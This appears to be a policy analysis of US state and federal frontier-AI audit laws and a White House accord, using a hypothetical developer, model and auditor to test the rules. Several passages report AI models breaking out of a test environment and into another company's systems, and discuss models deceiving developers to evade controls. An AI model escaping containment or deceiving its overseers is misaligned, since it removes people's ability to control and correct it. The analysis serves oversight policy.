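In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor each year to check that they were complying with the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill would impose stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

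Newsom also convened a group of experts, who set out a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener then rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow their advice, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, including a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a model, they must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has much the same requirements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative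 audit mandate". Larkfield could comply by stating in its framework that it consults third parties when it sees fit, and disclosing when it releases Heron that none of them tested the model.

Unlike with the Hiroshima reports, Larkfield could be fined for lying, but only if someone discovered the lie. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, the state risks enforcing SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Newsom's own experts had also written that "transparency alone is insufficient". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law.

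The main differences between the three states' laws are these:

| | Illinois | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

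### What an Illinois auditor checks

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in early July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had, together with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue the year before. A company that qualifies later gets 90 days before the requirement applies.

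The auditor checks compliance with the part of the Act that deals with frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Larkfield must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so Tarn has to check whether the company followed the framework as well as whether it published it.

The audit also covers some of what happens before release. The framework must describe how Larkfield protects unreleased model weights, how it manages risks from internal use, and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. Larkfield must also send the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

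It is still a compliance audit. If Larkfield's framework sets the danger threshold at 36 break-ins out of 40, Tarn checks whether Larkfield applied that threshold. Reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections are in other parts of the Act, so Tarn wouldn't have to check whether Larkfield reported an incident within 72 hours.

The public may not see the first audit reports until late 2028 or 2029. The Act's framework and audit requirements both start on January 1, 2028, an auditor needs some months of conduct to examine, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will have grown about twelvefold by the time the requirements start.

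### Who may do the audit

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by working with AI specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Until AI has its own standards, auditors will have to borrow them from finance and computer security. The state doesn't license auditors or approve Larkfield's choice.

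Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because few combine expertise in AI safety with formal audit experience and the independence the Act requires.

The Act's independence rules bar Larkfield from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, such as an ownership stake. Larkfield can pay Tarn for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result.

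Other cases are less clear because the Act doesn't define "financial interest". Suppose Tarn also has a $2 million contract to advise Larkfield on computer security. A court might count that as a financial interest, or might decide that the phrase covers only ownership and debts. Arthur Andersen had this kind of arrangement with Enron, which it both audited and advised, so it is a pity that legislators left the question open. They also didn't prohibit a rival developer from owning shares in an auditor. For individual staff, the Act relies on disclosure, requiring the audit report to list any conflicts of interest they have.

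Larkfield still chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system, and decides whether to rehire that auditor.

Illinois already requires large developers to pay the state their share of the cost of running the law. Legislators could have improved the law by having the state collect auditors' fees in the same way and assign the auditors.

### What the auditor may see

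The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. For security, Larkfield may require Tarn to read documents on Larkfield's premises and keep them confidential, and may restrict note-taking, copying, and removing or keeping material.

This access is fairly broad for a check on records. If Larkfield promised to run the break-in tests before its staff used a new model, Tarn could ask for the test logs, the approval emails and the date staff got access.

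But the Act doesn't explicitly let Tarn use Heron or interview the engineers. Tarn could argue that a model counts as "material", and that nobody can write the detailed assessment of internal controls that the law requires without talking to the people who operate them. Larkfield could reply that the legislators listed documents and would have mentioned models and staff if they had meant to include them. If Larkfield won, Tarn couldn't repeat the break-in tests, confirm that the model in the logs was the one in use, or ask the engineer why she skipped the test in March.

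Tarn would have some leverage because its report must explain its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed. Tarn could write that Larkfield refused all interviews, and Larkfield would struggle to remove that sentence because embarrassment is not a permitted reason for redaction.

The restrictions on notes are more worrying than they look. US financial auditors generally have to keep their working papers for seven years, so an inspector can later see which records the auditors sampled and what they concluded from each. If Larkfield didn't let Tarn take or keep notes, a second auditor would have to start over. Storing the notes on a locked computer at Larkfield would protect the company's secrets almost as well as restricting them.

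### Who gets to read the findings

Tarn's report must state whether Larkfield has "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess Larkfield's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the requirements. The report names everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor signs it.

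The words "substantially" and "material" leave Tarn a lot of room for judgment. If Larkfield tested eleven new models on time and one three days late, most auditors would probably call that substantial compliance. The same record would look much worse if the late one was the only model that could break into a hospital network. The Act doesn't specify how to weigh the number of late tests against the danger of the model tested late.

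Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

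Larkfield also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for access to the report, the Act grants it "with redactions" but does not entitle them to the full version. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the officials' possession from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit.

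This gap could matter if, for example, Tarn found Heron's weights on a server that any employee can reach. Larkfield would be right to keep the details from the public, because thieves could use them. But the attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, would get the same redacted report. Illinois already has to create a confidential channel for developers' summaries of internal-use risks, and it could have required full audit reports to go through that channel too.

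### Fines and reputations

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and not following the company's own framework. An unfavorable audit isn't itself a violation, but it could give the attorney general evidence of one.

The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a thorough audit might cost at least that much, so skipping the audit once might cost no more than doing it properly. A well-known company would still have reasons to comply, since the lawsuit would be public and the next fine could be three times as large.

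The Act contains no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. Supporters of auditing rely partly on reputation to deter it. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the Illinois bill, points out that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, as it destroyed Arthur Andersen.

That is true, but Andersen's failure became obvious because Enron went bankrupt. An AI auditor could wrongly pass a developer for years without anything going visibly wrong, and the first clear sign of its mistake might be the catastrophe the audit was meant to help prevent. Illinois would be safer if someone re-checked a sample of audits.

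### When federal rules could take over

Illinois will let a developer comply with federal rules instead of the state's only if the state agency finds that the federal incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's, and that the federal rules are intended to detect or reduce catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. The federal rules must also require independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the corresponding provisions in California and New York don't require audits.

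The condition is slightly stricter than Illinois's own law because it requires the federal audits to cover both the developer's risk assessments and its reporting of critical safety incidents. The auditor under Illinois's law doesn't have to check the reporting.

A federal "guidance document" can qualify, as can a law or regulation. If Larkfield chose to follow a guidance document and then fell short, it would violate Illinois law. Illinois might therefore be able to enforce guidance that the federal government could not, against companies that opted into it.

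### Models below the threshold

The Act's largest gap may be in its definition of a frontier model. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That figure includes training after the initial run, according to a clarification from Anthropic relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. This matters because Illinois also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold.

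Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. The word "most" in the statement allows for models above that threshold, and a commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more.

The Act's main duties apply only to a company's frontier models. Suppose Larkfield trained last year's model, Osprey, with 2 × 10^26 operations, then used better methods to train a more capable model, Heron, with only 0.7 × 10^26. Larkfield needs an annual audit only because it trained Osprey. Its framework has to cover only Osprey, so its auditor, Tarn, could sign a clean report without asking about Heron.

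Another 0.4 × 10^26 operations of reinforcement learning would bring Heron's total to 1.1 × 10^26, which could put it under the law. A developer that wanted to avoid an audit could stop training just short of the threshold. The definition also doesn't mention the computing that a larger model might use to write Heron's training data.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the threshold had already excluded a serious case from the rules. He was referring to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

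Even with a lower threshold, that incident might not have been reportable. Under the Illinois definition, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into a company's servers usually causes neither. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Larkfield's lawyers could dispute both conditions well past the 72-hour reporting deadline.

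Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one aimed mainly at competitors, though outsiders can't check the comparison while rivals keep their figures secret.

Even a tenfold cut to the computing threshold would help only temporarily. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need 10^25 in about two years. Kaplan, quoted in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training, a far better measure of capability than total computing. But he warns that developers could manipulate it and that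 it misses most of what reinforcement learning adds.

It would probably be simpler to use size or spending to decide which companies need an audit. The auditor would then cover each company's most capable models, however they were trained, so Tarn would have to ask about Heron.

### California registers auditors and Virginia studies licensing

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would assess AI systems. It also calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for them, according to the Transparency Coalition. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit."

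Neither law requires Larkfield to have an audit. California is therefore preparing a supply of auditors without creating much demand for them. Illinois is creating demand but not organizing a supply, and its developers will have been hiring auditors for a year before California's registry has to exist.

Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, Xinhua reports. A check on whether Larkfield follows SB 53 would probably count. Testing whether Heron can break into networks probably wouldn't, because that measures the model rather than the company's compliance. If so, much of the work that METR and similar groups do could continue without registration. That would spare small research teams the paperwork, but nobody could use the registry to find out which of them are good at testing.

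The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, adding to a patchwork of rules. This is a reasonable concern for a firm that works in several states. California's working groups could reduce the problem by adopting outside standards as they appear, but waiting for those standards would have left Illinois's auditors with even less guidance.

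OpenAI supported both measures and called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. Its support placed little burden on it, because neither law requires it to hire an auditor. Still, a developer that expects compulsory audits later has an interest in there being enough competent auditors.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study how the state could license independent verification organizations, through an existing agency or a new one, and to recommend legislation. The law places no duties on auditors or developers. The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended.

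### What a year of SB 53 left unsettled

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 review of California's approach from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. It argues that AI changes so quickly that an early rule may prove ineffective and hard to remove, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that others can check.

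Even so, the researchers think the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen the network of organizations that evaluate AI, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider some basic questions still open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

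This fairly cautious verdict partly supports the early critics of SB 53. Disclosure can produce evidence only if companies know what they have to disclose and someone competent checks it. Since finishing work on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

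### The proposed ASSURE Act

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would go well beyond disclosure by having the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. They would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. According to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from Bauer-Kahan's office, the strictest duties would apply to developers spending more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

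The important changes from the Illinois audit are who chooses the reviewer and when the reviewer arrives. If the state assigned the evaluator, Larkfield couldn't pick a lenient one. An evaluator already inside the company could also object before staff started using Heron, while an annual auditor might not arrive for another ten months.

The bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a developer disclose information about one. Developers would have 24 hours to report such incidents to the government, and one hour to alert an authority if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss-of-control incidents like those in the summer of 2026. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of those met SB 53's reporting threshold, and that companies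 voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about them.

AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. The law would then cover Heron, which at 0.7 × 10^26 is well above that threshold. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems. He also responds to the objection that heavy regulation protects the biggest companies from competition, arguing that the bill's meaningful restrictions would apply only to frontier developers and would put them at a disadvantage. This answers the objection for small developers but is less convincing for a company about to cross the $100 million line, which would suddenly have to accommodate evaluators that its established rivals had already learned to work with.

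Finding evaluators may be a harder problem. Few people are qualified, and California would need enough expertise of its own to choose well among them.

As of December 9, AB 1 was still a proposal. Its supporters include the state's attorney general, whose department is a sponsor, and the speaker of the Assembly, a co-author. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both favor new AI rules, though that doesn't commit Becerra to signing AB 1. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that legislators begin the session in earnest on January 4, 2027. A draft federal bill described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* may limit what they can do, because it would override state laws on AI development for three years.

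## Federal proposals and the White House accord in the United States

Congress could replace these state rules with national ones, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a law requiring audits of frontier developers. The most detailed proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broad draft from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. After hearing from researchers and civil society groups, they and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the House on July 23 as H.R. 9925.

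OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models had broken out of a test environment. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin called such a breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office.

### Three sizes of developer

The bill starts with the same computing threshold as Illinois, 10^26 operations, and then classifies developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

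| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | A report with each new model, covering how far third parties helped assess it; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published framework, an annual compliance audit, and regular summaries of internal-use risks |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

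Larger developers would also have all the duties of smaller ones, so a very large developer would face two kinds of review. The annual auditor would check whether Larkfield applied its threshold of 36 break-ins, and the IVO would ask whether 36 was too high. A developer that was large but not very large would get only the first check. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, and might use them to rule out the weakest thresholds.

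A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a level. Suppose a developer spent $20 billion of investors' money on a frontier model that only its own staff used, and earned $40 million from consulting. It would need neither a framework nor an auditor. Scott Franklin, another co-sponsor, said the bill targets a handful of companies and spares startups. That is a sensible aim, but a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI can afford an audit and doesn't need the exemption the revenue test gives it. Illinois's law has a similar gap.

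### The annual audit

Much of the wording on compliance audits matches the Illinois clause, and the differences mostly favor the auditor. Tarn would have a right of access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records, so it could interview the engineer who skipped the test in March. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. A developer that went a year without an audit could owe $365 million, so skipping the audit would be much more expensive than in Illinois.

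The federal audit is narrower than the Illinois one in one respect. Tarn would check only whether Larkfield followed its framework, whereas an Illinois auditor also checks the developer's reports on its models. The bill is also inconsistent about what the government sees. One clause gives the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything a developer publishes with redactions, but another gives her access only to a redacted audit report.

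### How an IVO would get a license and do its work

If Tarn wanted to assess very large developers, it would apply to the Under Secretary with a plan covering its tests and measures, how it would prescribe and check fixes, and how it would update its methods for new models. It would also name its subcontractors and give its staff's technical qualifications. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the application.

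To grant the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that Tarn had "demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". She would also have to find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models Tarn assessed met the bill's standard. No plan could guarantee that, because even hundreds of clean trials rule out little, so in practice she would be deciding how much uncertainty to accept.

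Independence from the whole industry is stricter than independence from one client. It would rule out a rival developer's stake in Tarn, which the Illinois law allows. Taken literally, though, it would disqualify every IVO, because the fees for this work come from the industry. The bill leaves the details to regulations on conflicts of interest, funding sources and staff, which would need to set how much of its income Tarn may earn from one developer and how soon someone who left Larkfield may review it.

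Larkfield would choose and pay its own IVO. This arrangement failed in Gujarat, although under the bill Tarn would risk losing its license. The bill also lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. If she sent a different IVO, she could use this power much as the Gujarat researchers used their repeat measurements.

Once hired, Tarn could ask for unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. Larkfield could impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Tarn would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access, and keep the supporting evidence for at least five years. A second reviewer could use that evidence to check the work, which Illinois's restrictions on notes might prevent.

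Larkfield's lawyers might still dispute whether the access clause covers Heron's weights. The clause doesn't mention weights or training data, although a later clause about state laws mentions both. The word "systems" is probably broad enough to cover them, but naming them in the access clause would avoid the dispute.

Tarn would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. The bill sets a tight timetable for each report:

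- Tarn sends the report to the Under Secretary and Larkfield at the same moment, so officials don't have to rely on Larkfield's account of it.
- Within 14 days, Larkfield tells Tarn in writing how it is carrying out the recommended fixes.
- Within another seven days, Tarn gives a signed opinion on whether Larkfield's response is good enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield sends the government the key findings and Tarn's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

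The Under Secretary and the attorney general could demand the full report and the evidence behind it. If either thought Larkfield had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would review the redactions. That is better than letting Larkfield alone decide what to redact, although the bill doesn't explicitly let her order Larkfield to restore the text.

A finding might not stand for the full six months, depending on what Larkfield did next. If Heron gained a new ability that invalidated an earlier assurance, Tarn would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that conclusions should lapse when their assumptions fail.

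### What happens to a bad reviewer, or a bad developer

The Under Secretary would have to revoke Tarn's license if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. She would also have to revoke it if a model that Tarn had verified fell below the required standard, unless Tarn had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that Larkfield failed to make. This exception would give Tarn a strong reason to report weaknesses, but Tarn might also recommend far more fixes than Larkfield needed, to protect itself.

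Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to work carefully. Licensed IVOs would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $2 billion because Tarn was careless could recover nothing from Tarn. There is a case for some protection, since a small nonprofit could never pay for a catastrophe and might not be able to buy insurance. But a cap on damages would have protected Tarn while still giving it a reason to be careful beyond the risk of losing its license.

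The bill would fine Larkfield for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but it doesn't list failing the assessment or rejecting Tarn's advice as finable violations. Regulations might make some fixes mandatory. On the text alone, though, Larkfield could publish a damning report, reply that it planned to change very little, and keep using Heron. Its customers might leave, and officials would know about the problem, but the government would need an emergency order to stop Heron.

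### Emergency orders

If Tarn decided that Heron fell short of the standard in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. That is a long time for an AI system, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the UK institute's test network took a little over five hours.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict Heron's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could take effect immediately, without a hearing if the danger was too urgent to wait for one, and would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days, and could be renewed only with new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of Heron and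 later models trained largely on its outputs.

The timetable is tight. Larkfield would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. Once it lapsed, the Secretary couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

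An IVO's warning might also lead to no action, because the Secretary "may" act but doesn't have to. The required reports to Congress cover orders issued but not warnings set aside. The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but any federal restriction on that ground would depend on the Secretary's willingness to act.

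The definition of the danger is also loose. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Any such risk that exists today is arguably "present", even if the disaster is years away. A cautious Secretary could use that reading to suspend many models. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but the drafters could have settled this with a time limit or an example.

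### Must the benefits outweigh the risk?

An IVO would measure Larkfield against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The House bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" will "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. Heron's invented figures showed that modest errors in these estimates can change whether the benefits outweigh the risk.

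The outcome of such a case could depend on the meaning of "ensure", because the bill doesn't specify how confident Tarn must be that the benefits are larger. Heron passes if Tarn may use its central estimate, but fails if Tarn must be confident that the benefits are larger even on fairly pessimistic assumptions.

Suppose, though, that Tarn could calculate everything exactly. The standard would still have odd results.

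A more useful model could do more harm before it failed. Heron, with benefits of $2 billion a year, could cause one $50 billion attack every 25 years and still break even. A rival's model with benefits of $200 billion a year could cause four such attacks a year. People outside the company who never use the model would bear much of that harm, while its users and owners got most of the benefits.

Larkfield could also leave out cheap precautions. If a $10 million filter would cut Heron's expected harm from $500 million a year to $250 million, any sensible company would buy it. A court deciding whether Larkfield had been negligent would probably ask why it hadn't. But Heron passes under the bill's definition without the filter, because the test compares total benefits with total risk. It would be better to ask whether each further safeguard is worth its cost.

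Finally, the benefit-risk test seems to count all of a model's benefits, but it counts only catastrophic harms. If criminals used Heron for 1,000 break-ins a year costing $5 million each, the damage would be $5 billion, more than double Heron's benefits. None of that damage would count, because no single break-in would come near the $1 billion threshold. Other laws may deal with smaller crimes, but a test that leaves out the harm from those crimes can't show that a model is worth having.

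A defender of the standard could answer that no IVO would apply it in this raw form. Tarn's license would depend on a plan with specific tests and measures, and the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for assessments. Tarn's plan might state, for example, that a developer needs extra safeguards once its model lets a novice complete five break-ins. That would be far more workable, but the approved plans would then matter more than the definition. Larkfield would have an incentive to hire the IVO with the easiest plan, unless the Under Secretary required all plans to be about equally strict.

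### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, and must consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted. The bill gives her no power to lower them.

Allowing increases is defensible because inflation will erode the dollar amounts and, as chips get cheaper, a university might one day train a harmless model with 10^26 operations. Allowing only increases also stops an agency from steadily expanding its own jurisdiction.

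But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, and to account for better algorithms. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models already fall below it. If the Under Secretary concluded in 2029 that dangerous models needed only 10^25 operations, she would have to ask Congress to change the law.

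Suppose again that Heron took only 0.7 × 10^26 operations to train. It would fall outside Larkfield's framework, Tarn's assessment, and the Secretary's emergency powers, unless Larkfield had trained it largely on the outputs of a larger model already under an order. Letting the Under Secretary move the threshold in both directions would solve much of this, as would covering a large developer's most capable models however it trained them.

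### Overriding the states

The bill would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law as the state laws the bill targets.

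The summary shows that the sponsors meant to override California's SB 53, but "new" is a strange word to use for that purpose. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California could argue that it imposes nothing new, and a court would start with the text rather than the summary.

The sponsors' main argument is that developers need one standard rather than a patchwork of state rules. Those rules differ little so far, since only Illinois requires an audit and a company can satisfy every state's incident-reporting deadline by meeting the shortest one. The argument will get stronger if other states add their own requirements. Larkfield could end up with an Illinois auditor, an evaluator assigned by California and a reviewer licensed by Virginia, all asking for the same logs. This duplication would also waste the time of the few qualified reviewers.

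However, the states acted first, and Congress borrowed almost all of the Illinois audit clause. It would have had less to borrow if federal law had stopped states from regulating in 2025. A federal minimum that states could exceed would let them keep experimenting, though it would also cause some duplication. The bill would still give states a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, and could sue developers unless the US attorney general had already sued over the same violation.

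The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal requirements, because the override has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. If the bill became law in March 2027, California's requirement to publish a framework would lapse immediately, and the federal one wouldn't begin until March 2028. IVO assessments would come later still. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules. If the first license took another six months, very large developers would have until about March 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first reports might not arrive until that September. The sponsors could avoid the gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement takes effect.

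The override could also leave models below the federal computing threshold without any required audit. It refers to "an AI model", which would include Heron at 0.7 × 10^26 operations. On that reading, the federal government wouldn't require an audit of Heron and no state could. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as arising from models above 10^26, so California could argue that the override doesn't cover risks from smaller models and that its proposed threshold of 10^25 is still lawful. A sentence letting states regulate models that the federal law doesn't cover would remove the doubt. California's registry would probably survive either way, because it puts obligations on auditors and the override protects only developers.

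OpenAI has called for mandatory national requirements based on capability. The FRONTIER Act would be mandatory and national, but its triggers are computing and money. A developer of OpenAI's size has an interest in dealing with one regulator, but that doesn't make the idea wrong. For very large developers, the federal rules would probably be strong enough to justify giving up the state ones once IVO assessments had begun. The case is much weaker for smaller developers and for any model under 10^26 operations.

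### Stalled in Congress

The bill's prospects in the current Congress look poor. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump still opposed federal legislation in late September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI, and called consensus elusive. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, had called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass this Congress.

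The Senate has had no more success. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators were working in mid-September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It would apply even to a company that fully followed a weak framework, although someone would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

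That same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a different bill on mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) gives the account from Warner's office. The objection prevented quick passage but didn't defeat the bill in a vote, and Warner promised to keep pushing it.

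### The White House accord

Also on September 29, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Under the agreement, as Duball describes it, the companies would adopt technical controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models. They would give their internal oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking or entering other systems. Outsiders would assess each company, and an independent committee of its board would review reports on the controls.

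None of these commitments had a date at first. A government task force on AI, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On December 3, after a meeting between the task force and the companies, the White House published deadlines, which Stan lists:

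- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Speed is the accord's one large advantage over the FRONTIER Act. Auditors should be in place three months after the signing, while IVO reports could be almost three years away even if Congress acts early in 2027. The published commitments also don't depend on a computing threshold, so an auditor could examine a company's most capable model however the company trained it. Both features would be useful if the companies gave their auditors serious work to do.

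### What the companies could still decide for themselves

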